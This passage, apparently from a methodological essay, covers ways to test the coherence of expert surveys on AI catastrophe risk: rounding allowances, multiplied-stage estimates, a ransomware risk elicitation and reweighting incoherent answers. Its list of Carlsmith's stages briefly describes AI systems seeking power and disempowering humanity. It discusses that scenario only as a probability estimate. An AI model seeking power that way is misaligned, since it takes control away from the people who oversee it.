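| Nested events | Two events, one of which includes the other | Impossible orderings | Answers in the right order but of the wrong size |
| Total probability | One person's chance of C, risk with C, risk without C, and overall risk | An overall risk that doesn't fit her own timeline | Gaps small enough to be rounding |
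| Direct estimate against multiplied stages | A chain of conditional estimates and a separate overall one | A whole that doesn't match its parts | Which of the two is wrong |
| Advance conditionals, then a resurvey | The same people before and after an event | Updates that differ from the ones people predicted | Whether other news justified the difference |

Split samples need many respondents for questions about extinction because people disagree so much. In Grace's survey, answers to the general question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much spread, a survey needs about 920 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. A panel of 280 experts, split in half, could reliably detect only effects of about eight points or more.

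Nested questions don't need a large sample, because one person's answers can be incoherent on their own. They are also useful for identifying people who have misread the form, like the 206 researchers in 2023 who gave a milestone a lower probability for a later deadline. But the check is weak. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance by 2050, by 2100 and by 3000 passes, and would still pass if she kept those answers however much her AI timeline changed.

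Resurveying the same experts comes closest to observing an actual update, provided that researchers compare each person's answers from before the event with her answers after it. They should also ask for the conditional estimates again after the event, and ask anyone whose estimate has changed whether she had a reason or had only forgotten her earlier answer.

### Allowing for rounding

The total-probability check is the most direct test of whether someone's risk estimate fits her timeline, but it must allow for round numbers. Suppose an expert gives these answers.

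| | Answer | Range it could stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2050 | 60% | 55–65% |
| Risk if it arrives by then | 10% | 7.5–12.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 1% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Overall risk | 5% | 2.5–7.5% |

If the first three answers are exact, they imply an overall risk of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%. Using the lowest value in each range gives 0.55 × 7.5% + 0.45 × 0.5%, or about 4.4%. The highest values give about 8.7%. This range overlaps with the 2.5–7.5% range for her overall answer, so rounding alone could explain the mismatch, and a researcher shouldn't call her incoherent. If she had said 2% overall, rounded to the nearest whole number, rounding couldn't explain the mismatch, because her true estimate would be at most 2.5% and the other answers imply at least 4.4%.

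The allowance for rounding makes the check fair but weak. Suppose she raises her estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2050 from 60% to 90% and forgets to change her other answers. Her answers then imply an overall risk of 9.1%, nearly twice the 5% she reports. But with the same allowance for rounding, the implied risk could be as low as 6.5%, and her 5% could stand for anything up to 7.5%. These ranges overlap, so she passes the check despite making the mistake it is meant to find.

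If she had given all four answers to the nearest whole percentage point, the implied risk would be at least 8.6% and her overall estimate at most 5.5%, so she would fail the check. Researchers running this check should therefore ask for more precise answers than people usually give, or ask afterwards how precise each number was meant to be. They should also collect all four numbers from the respondent, which the 2023 study of cruxes didn't do.

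Where the questions appear also matters. If all four are on one page, a careful respondent may do the sum and adjust her overall figure to fit. Researchers then learn what she thinks after reflection, but not whether she took her timeline into account in the figure she usually quotes. Asking for the overall risk first, on a separate page, would let them learn both.

### Do multiplied stages make the risk look too small?

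Another way to check an overall estimate is to break the route to disaster into stages and multiply their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith used six stages to reach his original estimate of 5%.

1. Advanced AI of the relevant kind becomes feasible by 2070 (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive (40%).
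4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in highly damaging ways (65%).
5. This ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier stages have happened, and the product is about 5%.

In their review *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues trace this kind of analysis to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events and combined their probabilities. They note that the method suits AI less well than it suits machines whose ways of failing can be listed in advance.

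Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages makes unlikely-sounding events look even less likely, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination in 2015, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. There are good reasons to expect such estimates to be too low, though Trump's victory doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong.

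People are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%. If five stages each deserve 80%, the product is 33%, but someone who cautiously says 65% each time gets 12%. People may also estimate a later stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Any one safeguard then fails with probability 50%, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three fail is 36.5%, because the first failure is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the others more likely to fail. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster.

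The reply is that none of these mistakes is in the multiplication. If each estimate is conditional on the stages before it, and the chain covers every route, the product is the only coherent answer. Direct estimates also have the opposite bias, because a vivid story can seem more likely than its least likely part. An expert who says 30% overall but 5% by stages knows she has two estimates to reconcile, and the lower one isn't necessarily wrong.

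Researchers can look for the bias by asking the expert to build a second chain that leads to safety. She might list the things that must go right for humanity to keep control, then multiply their probabilities. If the first chain puts the risk at 5% and the second puts the chance of safety at 20%, the two add up to only 25% when they should add up to 100%. Cautious estimates at each stage have probably made both products too low.

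Long chains also tire people out. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) first asked experts to estimate every variable in its model, which took far too long. It then asked for a single judgment of each scenario, with a list of factors to bear in mind. Participants found this too demanding as well, and their answers didn't show which factors had influenced their judgment. The third version used questions of intermediate detail, and nobody complained. Two or three well-chosen stages may therefore be more useful than ten for checking coherence.

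### Nine experts and a ladder of tasks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divided the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses into ten factors, including the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. For each factor, nine cybersecurity experts saw a baseline value for attackers who use little or no AI. Then, for each of five increasingly difficult benchmark tasks, they estimated the value if attackers had AI that could solve that task.

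The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed one another's reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters and answered all the questions again.

Surveys rarely test so directly whether a person's estimate of harm depends on her assumptions about AI. Each expert gives five estimates in one sitting, one for each level of AI capability, so there is no need to wait for AI to improve. The researchers noticed two odd sets of answers. One expert seemed to ignore the baseline and gave a value for attackers *with* AI that was only a third of the baseline value. Another gave the same value at all five levels for one factor.

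Neither expert's answers break a rule of probability. The first expert may have thought the baseline was much too high, and the second may have believed that this factor doesn't depend on AI capability. The number of ransomware gangs, for instance, might depend more on policing than on software. But Murray and colleagues suspect that the first expert hadn't taken in all the information, and carelessness could explain the second expert's answers too. An automatic message reading "Do you mean that AI would make these attackers less effective?" would have settled the question.

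The study also includes a measure called "coherence to consensus", which tests whether experts give wider ranges when their guesses are further from the group's average. This has little to do with coherence in the sense used here. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues take a low correlation as a sign that an expert may be over- or underconfident. That assumes everyone has the same information, but an expert who knows something the others don't can coherently give a narrow range far from the average.

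The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, and partly because experts don't know what solving a very hard benchmark problem implies about real crime. The same uncertainty kept the virology test from being a good guide to biological risk.

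Providing this much detail takes experts a lot of work. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates with reasons, twice, and the team approached 43 people to find nine who agreed. With only nine experts, two odd sets of answers can't show how common such mistakes are.

### Repairing contradictory answers

The simplest repair is to show respondents the contradiction and let them decide what to change, as the studies of conditional trees and of economic growth both did. Respondents know things the researcher doesn't, such as whether they misread a deadline or never believed their overall figure. But they may change whichever number is easiest, and after any revision the published answers look more coherent than people naturally are. Researchers who want to measure incoherence should keep the first answers as well.

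If respondents can't be asked again, a computer can move each person's answers to the nearest coherent set. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI and a 5% chance of extinction from AI in any way. The nearest coherent answers, measured by squared distance, are 7.5% for both. By the theorem described earlier, this pair is closer to the truth than the original pair whatever happens, though the improvement can be tiny.

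The result also depends on what "nearest" means. If someone puts extinction at 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, the midpoint is 2.5% when measured in percentage points and about 1 in 17,000 when measured by ratio. Either midpoint would make the answers coherent, but the two differ by a factor of more than 400. The rules of probability don't determine which one to use, so when answers conflict this badly, it seems better to ask the person again than to calculate a compromise.

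A group's forecast can also give more weight to coherent people. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues tested this in 2013 by asking forecasters extra questions that were logically related to the main one. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average. In 2018, David Mandel and colleagues gave intelligence analysts a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. That figure includes the benefit of averaging, which often helps a good deal on its own.

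There is evidence that coherence goes with accuracy, at least on questions with known answers. Incoherent answers to these often suggest that someone is guessing or not paying attention. It is much less clear whether coherence goes with accuracy on questions about AI catastrophe. Someone who answers 0% to every question about risk passes all the checks, and so does someone with a consistent but mistaken theory. Weighting by coherence would favour both over a thoughtful expert who is still struggling to reconcile her timeline with her fears about AI.

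Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other ways to identify skilled forecasters when outcomes are years away, including how people behave while forecasting and how their judgments compare with those of their peers. Researchers could test coherence on AI questions that resolve within a year before using it to weight estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already forecasts benchmark scores. If the members with the most coherent scenario forecasts also predict those scores best, it would be reasonable to give them somewhat more weight on capabilities, but doing the same for extinction would still go well beyond the evidence.
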